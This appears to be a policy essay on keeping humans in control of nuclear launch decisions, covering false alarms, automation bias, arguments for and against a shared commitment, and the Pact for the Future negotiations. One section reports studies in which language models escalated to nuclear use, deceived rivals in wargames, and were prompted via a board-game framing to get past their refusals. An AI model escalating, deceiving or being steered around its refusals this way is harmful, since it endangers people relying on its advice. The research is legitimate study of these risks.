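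Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer during the Oko false alarm of 1983, faced this problem from lower in the chain of command. On the night of 26 September, he was at the command centre near Moscow that received the satellites' data when the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that ground radars had detected nothing, and that he did not trust such a new system. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

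It is uncertain how close this came to war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him might also have doubted the report. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the evidence on Soviet false alarms as fragmentary and drawn largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The main facts about that night are well established, but Petrov's reasoning is known chiefly from his own later accounts.

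Petrov judged the information a leader would have relied on, before any leader had to decide. A government could replace officers like him with software that sends its warnings directly to the president, and the president would still make the decision. The Secretary-General's call, in its usual wording, would allow this, but a demand for human control of every critical action would rule it out, because confirming an attack is as critical as any other step in the process.

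The American system had a comparable failure in June 1980, when a faulty computer component made displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that duty officers at the command centres below NORAD, the North American air defence command, had one display with direct data from some of the sensors and another with NORAD's analysis of all of them. The four centres also held a conference call at any sign of a threat. An officer who sees both displays can notice when they disagree. If an AI system merged everything into one assessment, the officer could only accept or reject it.

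### Why an alarm can be right only 9 per cent of the time

Even a very good warning system can mislead, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack is under way in one of every million checks, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm in one of every 100,000 checks when there is no attack.

In 100 million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. The other 99,999,900 checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 9 per cent. The system makes very few mistakes per check, but attacks are so rare that false alarms still outnumber them by about ten to one.

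A leader could easily misread a warning system's detection rate. If advisers say that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has detected one, many people would conclude that there is a 99 per cent chance they are under attack. But if the system raises 1,000 false alarms for every 99 real attacks it detects, a president who ordered a launch at every alarm would be responding to a false alarm 1,000 times out of 1,099, even though a human made every decision.

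The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Real alarms in 100 million checks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack per million checks | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| A crisis, with one attack per 10,000 checks | 9,900 | 1,000 | 91% |
| One attack per million checks, and a second, independent sensor must agree | 98 | 0.01 | More than 99.9% |
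| The same, but the second sensor repeats every error of the first | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

The assumed rate of one attack per million checks is probably too high. If the system ran a check every minute, that rate would mean an attack about every two years. With a more realistic rate, far fewer than 9 per cent of alarms would be correct.

In the crisis row the system is no better than before, but nine in ten alarms are now correct because an attack was already more likely. A leader therefore has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, using intelligence that AI may also have shaped. The Soviet Union tried something like this in the 1980s with VRYAN, a computer model that assessed the danger of an American surprise attack from reports its intelligence officers had orders to collect. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses the case to show that biased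 instructions for collecting data can create a feedback loop that strengthens leaders' existing fears.

The last two rows show why the American rule of two independent sources is valuable and how AI could weaken it. If one AI model interprets the readings from both sources, a flaw in the model can produce the same false report of an attack twice, and the leader will believe that two sources have independently confirmed it. Developers would also struggle to find such a flaw in advance. Su and colleagues note that there have been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data.

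### A ranked list of options

AI can also influence a leader after the warning, when advisers present the possible responses. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission, where it is used to analyse large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The paper also reports that some advocates want automation to help commanders, including the president, choose among options.

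Suppose software evaluates thousands of possible strikes and shows the president the three it ranks highest, in order. The president can choose any of them or none, but the software has already excluded other responses, perhaps including a smaller strike or a delay until more information arrives. Its estimates of casualties and the chances of success also make one option look better than another. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar danger for fighter pilots. If an AI system quickly gave a pilot a list of targets, the pilot might not notice in the rush that a civilian aircraft had been wrongly marked as an enemy.

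For humans to control every critical action, staff would need to know why the software rejected the other options and have time to restore one. They could do much of this checking in peacetime, when planners have months to examine the list of options. It is much harder to check a list that the software revises during an attack.

Software outside the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system may also influence the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) warns that leaders may not know AI has affected their understanding of a crisis. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wants intelligence and military staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A demand limited to human control of the NC3 system would not cover a chatbot's summary in an intelligence report.

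### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in automated advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested for it with simulated drone strikes. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a series of eight images, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol for enemies or allies. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

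Every missile launch in the experiment met the demand for a human decision, since the robot had told people that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. The robot disagreed with them at random in half of the 12 rounds. When it did, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about killing in 61.9 per cent. They had been right 72.1 per cent of the time on their own, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed, only slightly better than chance.

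These figures overstate how gullible the participants were. They did not know that the advice was random, and they never learned which answers were right. Those who followed the advice had also been less confident initially, at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. It is reasonable to listen to a second opinion when unsure, but a leader with only a few minutes to judge an ambiguous warning would also be unsure.

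Military training may help people resist wrong advice from AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received sometimes incorrect advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The rates were 18.2 and 8.3 per cent in the trials where the advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

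The comparison has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets also did much better in practice, getting 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the public. The public were close to guessing, so they had good reason to accept help. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they cannot show that training caused it.

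Kahn and colleagues found the opposite error far more often. Both groups did not adopt correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although the test could not show whether they distrusted the software or were confident in their first answer. Overruling a machine can cause a disaster as well as prevent one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

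A system's design also affects how people use its advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort and when they already thought well of AI. This suggests that nuclear warning systems should make it as easy to question an alarm as to accept it.

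None of these experiments involved presidents, nuclear weapons or a group of advisers, so their percentages cannot predict how a leader would behave. They do show that people with the final choice can still follow bad advice. The West Point cadets were about twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Officers can use information about testing well if it is accurate, but nobody can test a nuclear warning system against a real nuclear attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green fear that years without a visible failure could persuade leaders to trust such a system anyway.

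## The case for a shared commitment and the objections to it

Guterres makes the call in a sentence or two each time and leaves most of the argument for it unstated. A government that wanted to join a shared commitment on his grounds would have to believe four things:

1. Handing launch decisions to machines makes an unintended nuclear war more likely.
2. Shrinking decision times could tempt states to do it anyway.
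3. A shared public commitment makes that less likely.
4. Such a commitment is worth seeking before states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

The argument depends on all four, and the third is the most doubtful. Officials disagree about what counts as a human decision, but the clearest example of a system that removes it is one that could launch without anyone ordering it to at the time.

### Machines and unintended war

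Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that AI trained on simulated attacks is more likely to have a hidden flaw, and that an enemy or a third party might hack it or feed it false signals. Speed adds to the danger because nobody could undo a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

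Critics reply that people make mistakes too. Horowitz himself notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal errors in war. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer and could do the same for parts of nuclear operations. If software recognises a missile launch sooner, the president gets more time to think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mostly about the dangers of AI, concedes that handing decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational.

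The argument from better warning is a strong objection to Guterres's November 2026 statement that integrating AI with NC3 would be a recipe for catastrophe, but a much weaker one to the first premise. Faster warning helps because a person can use the extra minutes, which nobody can do if a machine launches by itself. The benefit may also come late. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first and perhaps too little later, once it has improved, so the same warning software could be dangerous in one decade and useful in the next.

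A more direct challenge to the premise is that automatic retaliation might prevent a war. A leader who expects a first strike to kill her and cut her communications has a reason to launch at the first alarm. If she knows her forces will retaliate without her, she can wait to see whether the alarm is real. Her enemy also has less to gain from striking first. Schwartz and Horowitz report a version of this argument, although they find very few scholars who want to automate nuclear use.

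Automatic retaliation replaces one risk of error with another. The leader is less likely to act on a false alarm, but the machine may wrongly detect an attack and launch with nobody able to stop it. Which risk is greater depends on error rates that no one can measure in advance. A state can also get most of the benefit while leaving the final choice to an officer, as former insiders say Perimeter did. The challenge therefore limits the first premise. Automatic retaliation might be safer than a leader who launches at every alarm, but it is probably more dangerous than the same system with a person making the final decision.

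### How AI models behave in nuclear scenarios

Three research teams published tests in 2026 in which large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, faced decisions about nuclear weapons. No government has said it wants such a model to control a launch, but officials may well use one for advice.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides also announced their intended actions, and could lie. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

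At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war broke out in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, a final warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

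Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out war, it typically peaked at 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario, because only some scenarios had deadlines. But anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it very cautious, and a real nuclear warning comes with a deadline.

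Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. He varied how well the country was doing and the language of the prompt, and ran each combination 30 times. Five models recommended a launch in nearly every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so less often, and its answer depended on the language. When its side was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it did so in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese.

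Touchent's launch rates are a poor guide to what the models would advise in a real crisis. He made launching the winning move every time, told the models that their leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians. He also presented the decision as a board game, because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. The effect of language is more worrying, because translation didn't change the military situation.

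The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises, and the researchers used real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. On average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real strategies.

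The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, so engineers could reduce this variation, but the effects of deadlines and language would be harder to remove.

Nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of Payne's games but in under 2 per cent of Jensen and colleagues' answers. The results differ partly because Payne counted whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The pressure to win probably explains much of the remaining difference.

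None of the three tests put people through the same scenarios as the models, so they cannot show that the models are more dangerous than human leaders. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. But the tests support the first premise, because a launch system should respond the same way to the same facts, and these models often did not.

### Whether any state would automate a launch

The American strategists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might have to let an AI system order a nuclear response. They wrote that a submarine-launched missile takes only about 15 minutes to arrive, and that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might take six. The president might then have no time to decide. Under their proposal, the president would approve a set of responses in advance, and an AI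 system would detect the attack, choose the response that fitted and order it.

They offered this as one of four options. The others were to build forces that could survive a surprise attack, to strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, and to put enemies under the same time pressure until they agreed to negotiate. They also warned that AI often fails. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

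Many specialists think governments agree with O'Brien, which would make Guterres's call redundant. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control. Horowitz gives reasons to believe them, arguing that armed forces want weapons that work and full control of the most destructive ones, and that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that developers have long struggled to make AI systems resist manipulated data.

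It is probably right about the United States today, but a state's intentions can change with its fears. Horowitz argues that the main influence is a state's confidence in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country with submarines at sea can wait, while one with a few vulnerable missiles may feel that it cannot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly suggests that automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Speakers in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argued that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Russia also has a precedent in Perimeter, which the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 still existed and was on "combat duty", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*.

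AI could increase these fears by helping an enemy find the weapons meant for retaliation. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas might detect passing submarines. Horowitz doubts that this would make a disarming strike possible soon, because the attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and watching the submarines would take a huge number of sensors. But a government might still automate its forces if it merely believed they were exposed.

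A state might also automate launch decisions to frighten others, even if it was not short of time. In the first of Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on a Russian invasion of Estonia, 800 members of the British public put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch. In a later experiment, 117 members of parliament put the chance at about 39 per cent whether a computer or a human controlled the launch, but their support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when it was automated.

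Governments could also come close to automating launch decisions without ever deciding to, through a series of steps that each keep a person in charge but leave that person less to do. The US Defense Department's 2022 strategy for a joint command network relies on AI to analyse incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that one of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate NC3 into that network.

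The redundancy objection therefore limits the second premise. Short decision times alone are unlikely to tempt a state to automate launch decisions if it trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, though they could tempt other states. The objection also makes the call easier to accept, since a government that does not want to automate these decisions gives up nothing by promising not to.

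### Whether anyone could check the promise

A promise that requires governments to give up nothing may have little value, especially if nobody can check whether they keep it. Governments can count missile launchers from a distance, which the Arms Control Association thinks would make a freeze on their number easier to verify. They cannot check launch software this way, because a system that waits for human approval looks the same from outside as one that does not. The difference may be a setting that a technician can change after the inspectors leave.

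To read the code, inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems. What they learned could help an enemy disable those systems, so a government would have a legitimate reason to refuse. Even if it agreed, the inspectors could not be sure they had seen the version in use. Procedures are no easier to check, because a manual may require an officer's approval while the officer has orders always to give it.

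Schwartz and Horowitz discuss the reverse problem, proving that an automatic system is on. A state that claimed to have switched one on would have to convince its enemies, perhaps with a demonstration, or it might prefer to keep them guessing. In their experiments, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. Real leaders might have no such confirmation, and a state that had kept its promise would find it just as hard to prove that its system was off.

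An unverified promise can still have some effect. Officials and legislators can quote it when they oppose a proposal to automate launch decisions, and rivals have slightly less reason to build such a system themselves. A government that breaks the promise also risks exposure, since insiders sometimes talk, as they did about Perimeter. Horowitz suggests a confidence-building agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, that would give governments a forum for sharing information about incidents involving autonomous military systems.

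Campaigners have proposed several partial checks. The Arms Control Association wants states to keep AI warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and to stop using AI to select nuclear targets. It also proposes regular reports to a standing group of government experts and "firebreaks", which would automatically block any step towards nuclear use that a human has not approved. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that the major nuclear-armed states begin with technical talks on firebreaks.

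Physical disconnection looks the most useful of these, because an inspector can trace a cable more easily than read a large program, and reconnecting it takes more work than changing a setting. But the inspector would need access to the building, and there might be a second cable elsewhere. Reports to an expert group would include only what governments chose to disclose.

Another approach is to make cheating less attractive by giving leaders more time to decide. A leader who has hours has much less reason to want a machine that decides in seconds. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, asks nuclear-armed states to give decision-makers more time to judge whether information is reliable. The Arms Control Association also wants those states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

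The verification objection refutes any strong version of the third premise, in which rivals could safely plan their forces around each other's promises. It does not refute a weaker version, in which a shared commitment makes automation somewhat less likely, but there is little direct evidence for that. The commitment would probably have the least effect where the danger is greatest, on a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

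### The disarmament objection

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) promotes the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans them. In its written proposals for the Pact, ICAN quoted its executive director, Melissa Parke, who had argued that regulating the new risks from technology "will never be enough". She called attempts to make arsenals safe or secure from cyberattack "fundamentally futile". ICAN did not discuss the rule that humans must decide on nuclear use, but opponents of nuclear weapons have good reason to be suspicious of it.

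A rule about who may decide to use nuclear weapons seems to accept that somebody may. If the rule were in an agreed text, a nuclear-armed state could cite it as proof that it was a responsible owner. It could also defend a strike by saying that its president had ordered it properly, even though the strike would kill as many people as one ordered by a machine. The rule also lets governments take credit for an easy promise while they refuse a harder one. In their reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia and the United States both affirmed the human role in nuclear decisions. At the same conference, according to the Arms Control Association, the five nuclear-weapon States forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations.

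Guterres replies that the demand applies only until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Forbidding one way of starting a nuclear war does not permit the others. He has also asked states that have nuclear weapons to commit never to use them.

The reply works only if the text keeps the time limit. Guterres left it out of half his versions of the call, and negotiators could easily do the same. "Until elimination" also sets no date, so a temporary rule could last as long as the weapons do.

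Parke's claim that regulation will never be enough is compatible with the fourth premise, since a measure can be worth having without being enough. To refute the premise, critics would have to show that the rule reduced no risk or that it delayed disarmament. Delay would be hard to show, because nuclear-armed states were putting off disarmament long before Guterres made the call. The objection bears more on how states should word a commitment than on whether they should make one. The Nobel laureates' declaration, for example, calls for human control because AI is fallible, and for at least two people to take part in any decision on nuclear use because humans are fallible too. A commitment worded this way that kept the time limit would be hard to read as approval of a nuclear strike.

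## What happened to the call in the Summit of the Future negotiations

The call does not appear in Actions 25 to 27 of the Pact, which cover nuclear weapons, disarmament and new technology. It is also absent from the matching passages of the first draft of January 2024 and the revisions of May, July and August. A fourth revision followed on 13 September, but by then the nuclear passages had almost reached their final wording. There is therefore no evidence that the call was ever in the text for negotiators to delete.

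Three other recommendations from the Secretary-General's policy brief did go into the first draft, nearly word for word, but states weakened all three over the next eight months.

### How states negotiated the text

The General Assembly had decided in resolution 76/307 that states would agree on the Pact by consensus before the summit. Any member state, including the nine with nuclear weapons, could therefore hold up the whole document over a single sentence.

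As co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Germany and Namibia chaired the meetings and wrote the drafts, but they had no power to settle disputes. They revised the text in response to what governments wanted, aiming for a version that nobody would reject. According to CADE's *Germany and Namibia, co-facilitators of the Summit of the Future* (2024), they released the first version, called the zero draft, on 26 January 2024. Ambassadors from four other countries did the same work for the two annexes. *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) describes 18 months of negotiation, with many difficult rounds behind closed doors.

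Near the end, the co-facilitators used a silence procedure to find out whether they had a deal. In this procedure, they send every government the text with a deadline, and the text counts as agreed if nobody objects in time. If a government objects, or "breaks silence", the talks resume. The procedure lets reluctant governments accept a text without endorsing it aloud. It also makes objecting easy, because one letter is enough.

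The co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure on 27 August, with a deadline of 3 September, but the silence was broken. IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) reports that civil society groups learned two days after the deadline that negotiations were continuing. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) refers to "a series of broken silence procedures" before the summit. The President of the General Assembly submitted the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) as a draft resolution dated 20 September, two days before the Assembly adopted it.

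Because the talks were closed, the drafts are good evidence of what the text said at each stage, but they don't record who asked for a change and give little indication of why. A diplomat could have proposed a clause on human decisions in a meeting and withdrawn it the same afternoon without it ever appearing in a draft.

### What the zero draft took from the policy brief

According to a UN meeting record from October 2023, a Secretariat official told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that the policy brief would hopefully provide "useful food for thought" for the summit.

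The co-facilitators used the brief heavily. In paragraph 49 of the zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), states would have welcomed the brief's recommendations in general terms, and later in the same chapter they would have adopted several of them.

Paragraph 80 closely follows Action 1 of the brief, and its requests come in the same order. Until states had eliminated nuclear weapons, the nuclear-weapon States were to take steps to prevent any use of them, "including through mistake or miscalculation". They were also to develop transparency and confidence-building measures, carry out existing disarmament commitments faster and reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security strategies.

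The co-facilitators made two changes, both of which favoured the nuclear-armed states. Paragraph 80 covers only the five nuclear-weapon States, not all the nuclear-armed states Guterres had addressed. The co-facilitators also replaced his request for a commitment never to use nuclear weapons with a request for steps to prevent their use.

Paragraph 88 repeats the Secretary-General's proposal for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems, but replaces his 2026 deadline with "without delay". Paragraph 89 turns the process he suggested into a commitment to develop "norms, rules and principles" for military AI, with industry, universities and civil society taking part.

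They also kept the brief's division of subjects, with nuclear weapons in one part of the chapter on peace and security and new technologies in another. The nuclear paragraphs do not mention AI, and the technology paragraphs do not mention nuclear weapons. The same is true of the revisions of May, July and August and of the adopted text. The call concerns both subjects, so neither part was an obvious place for it.

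### Three recommendations, draft by draft

The table follows the three recommendations from the brief to the Pact.

| Text | Preventing nuclear use | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy brief, July 2023 | Nuclear-armed states should commit never to use the weapons and should avoid "mistakes or miscalculations" | Treaty by 2026 banning systems that lack human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law | Multilateral process to develop norms, rules and principles |
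| Zero draft, 26 January 2024 | Nuclear-weapon States should prevent any use, including by mistake or miscalculation | The same treaty, "without delay" | Commitment to develop the norms through a multilateral process |
| Rev.1, 14 May | Nuclear-weapon States should prevent any use or threat of use | Treaty by 2026 banning all systems that select targets and apply force without human control | "Robust mechanisms", such as norms |
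| Rev.2, 17 July | All states, especially the nuclear-weapon States, should make every effort to ensure the weapons are never used again | Urgent discussions to develop an instrument, with a reference to human control | Identify and address the risks |
| Rev.3, 27 August | All possible steps to prevent nuclear war | Urgent discussions to develop an instrument of any kind, with no reference to human control | Identify and address the risks |
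| Adopted Pact, 22 September | All possible steps to prevent nuclear war | As in Rev.3 | Continue to assess the risks |

In the first revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 14 May, the co-facilitators cut the reference to nuclear mistakes and miscalculation, which had lasted less than four months. They also cut the requests for transparency and for a smaller role for nuclear weapons. The revision asked the nuclear-weapon States to prevent "any use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons, a tougher request because it added threats.

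Paragraph 80 of the zero draft was the best place for the call. It already contained a request that the relevant governments prevent the use of nuclear weapons by mistake, and a negotiator could have added a few words about keeping launch decisions with humans. After May, the text no longer contained such a request.

The second revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, dated 17 July 2024, said that states would "take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war", and the phrase remained in Action 25 of the final Pact. It covers safeguards against error, since a nuclear war could start by accident. Governments could therefore cite it to support a rule that only humans may order a launch, but they could also cite it to support a larger arsenal, on the theory that deterrence prevents war. States therefore kept the general aim and dropped the specific recommendation.

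In May, the co-facilitators strengthened the recommendation on autonomous weapons, which was later weakened. They restored the 2026 deadline and widened the ban. Under the brief and the zero draft, the treaty would have prohibited only systems that both lacked human control and could not comply with international humanitarian law. Under the May text, it would prohibit any autonomous weapon that selects targets and applies force without human control, even if the weapon could comply with the law.

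For about two months, the draft proposed a treaty that might have banned letting a computer launch nuclear missiles by itself. The co-facilitators never mentioned nuclear weapons in that paragraph, however, and may not have had them in mind.

By 17 July the draft no longer included the treaty or the deadline. States would now "advance with urgency discussions" through the existing intergovernmental process, a group of governmental experts in Geneva. That group also works by consensus, so any country that opposed a ban could keep opposing it there. In the August draft the co-facilitators named the group and added that the talks should aim at an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it could be a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct. They also cut the last reference to human control.

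As a result, the phrase "human control" does not appear in Actions 25 to 27. The Pact is weaker on this point than all three drafts published up to July.

In response to the adopted text, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots insisted that the instrument must be legally binding and ensure meaningful human control over the use of force. Guterres viewed the text more favorably and told the summit that the Pact committed states to steps to govern the use of lethal autonomous weapons. This was an optimistic description, since the states had agreed only to continue talks.

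The commitment on military AI weakened at almost every stage. The January draft would have committed states to developing norms through a multilateral process. The May draft dropped the process and made norms one example of the "robust mechanisms" that states would establish. The July and August drafts dropped norms too and committed states to "identify and address" the risks. In Action 27 of the Pact, states agree only to "continue to assess" the risks and opportunities, in consultation with others.

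The wording changed from addressing the risk to assessing it in the last four weeks of the negotiations. A government can assess a risk indefinitely without doing anything to address it. The word "continue" also implies that states are already doing what the Pact asks of them.

The headings changed in the same direction. In May, states promised to address the risks of emerging technologies. By August, they promised first to seize the opportunities and then to address the potential risks "posed by their misuse". Misuse usually means something like a terrorist using a drone or a criminal using a chatbot. Guterres's call is about a government deliberately connecting AI to its own nuclear forces, which that government would not consider misuse.

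### The bargain over the nuclear passages

A small group of states wrote most of the final nuclear text. Liang, Kuramitsu and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, report that the disarmament language in the third revision came out of intensive discussions between the five nuclear-weapon States and the New Agenda Coalition. The coalition's members, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, have no nuclear weapons and press the states that do to disarm. The other four nuclear-armed states took no part in these discussions, though each could still object to the result.

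Nobody has published a record of the talks, but the July and August drafts differ enough that comparing them suggests what each side got.

The nuclear-weapon States got a text that no longer singles them out. In July the co-facilitators had addressed them by name in two passages. One asked them in particular to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used again, and asked all states to avoid "inflammatory rhetoric" about nuclear use. The other called on them not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The August text dropped both passages, along with a sentence recognising total elimination as "the only absolute guarantee" against nuclear use. States would still honour the security assurances they had already given, but the text no longer identified which states had given them.

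The New Agenda Coalition got a commitment to nuclear disarmament with fewer qualifications. The July draft would have recommitted states to "making progress towards the ultimate goal" of eliminating nuclear weapons, in the context of general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of nearly all weapons. Nuclear-armed states like that condition because it can postpone nuclear disarmament until everyone else has disarmed. The August draft recommitted states "to the goal of the total elimination of nuclear weapons". It moved general and complete disarmament to a separate paragraph, which describes removing the danger of nuclear war as the immediate goal.

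That paragraph closely resembles a passage in the final document of the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, in 1978. Negotiators were short of time, so they reused language that was safe because every government had accepted it for decades. No text accepted by all UN members had included a rule about AI and nuclear launch.

Bargaining continued after August and mostly weakened the language on disarmament. States had earlier committed in the draft to speed up disarmament "through concrete actions", but those three words were removed. The changes to a proposal for a fourth special session on disarmament were typical. In the May and July drafts, states recommended holding the session. In the August draft, they recommended starting to prepare for it. In the final Pact, they recommend that the General Assembly "pursue work that could support preparation" of one.

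The outcome still had some value for the states that want disarmament. Kuramitsu (2024), in *World Leaders Adopt UN ‘Pact for the Future’*, quotes Guterres calling it "the first agreed multilateral support for nuclear disarmament in more than a decade". The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences in 2015 and 2022 had both ended without an agreed document. Neither of these two accounts of the talks mentions the nuclear-weapon States and the coalition discussing AI.

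### What campaigners and governments proposed

People outside the talks raised the issue of AI and nuclear weapons. The UN invited organisations to submit wording for each chapter of the Pact. Soka Gakkai International's *Inputs for the Pact for the Future* shows that the UN's form allowed 2,000 words in total and asked for concrete, concise language.

In its submission, ICAN asked states to acknowledge, in the chapter on science and technology, that applying new technology to nuclear weapons systems raises the risk of nuclear war, and that the only way to remove this risk is to remove the weapons. It also wanted the nuclear-armed states to commit to eliminating their nuclear programmes within a fixed time, and all other states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It did not ask for a rule that humans must make launch decisions. None of its main requests succeeded, and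 Action 25 does not mention the treaty by name.

ICAN's submission also quotes a declaration from December 2023, eight weeks before the zero draft, in which the members of the prohibition treaty said that the international community must address developments in science and technology "in the nuclear domain". These states therefore had the subject in mind, but in this sentence they did not propose who should decide on nuclear use.

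*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) makes a more technical proposal, that the nuclear-weapon States quickly agree to a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models. It also suggests unofficial talks among experts on practical ways to assure human oversight. The moratorium would have gone well beyond the call, since it would keep some kinds of AI out of a state's nuclear systems altogether. But it was meant for five governments dealing with each other, a more natural setting for such an arrangement than a 56-point agreement among 193.

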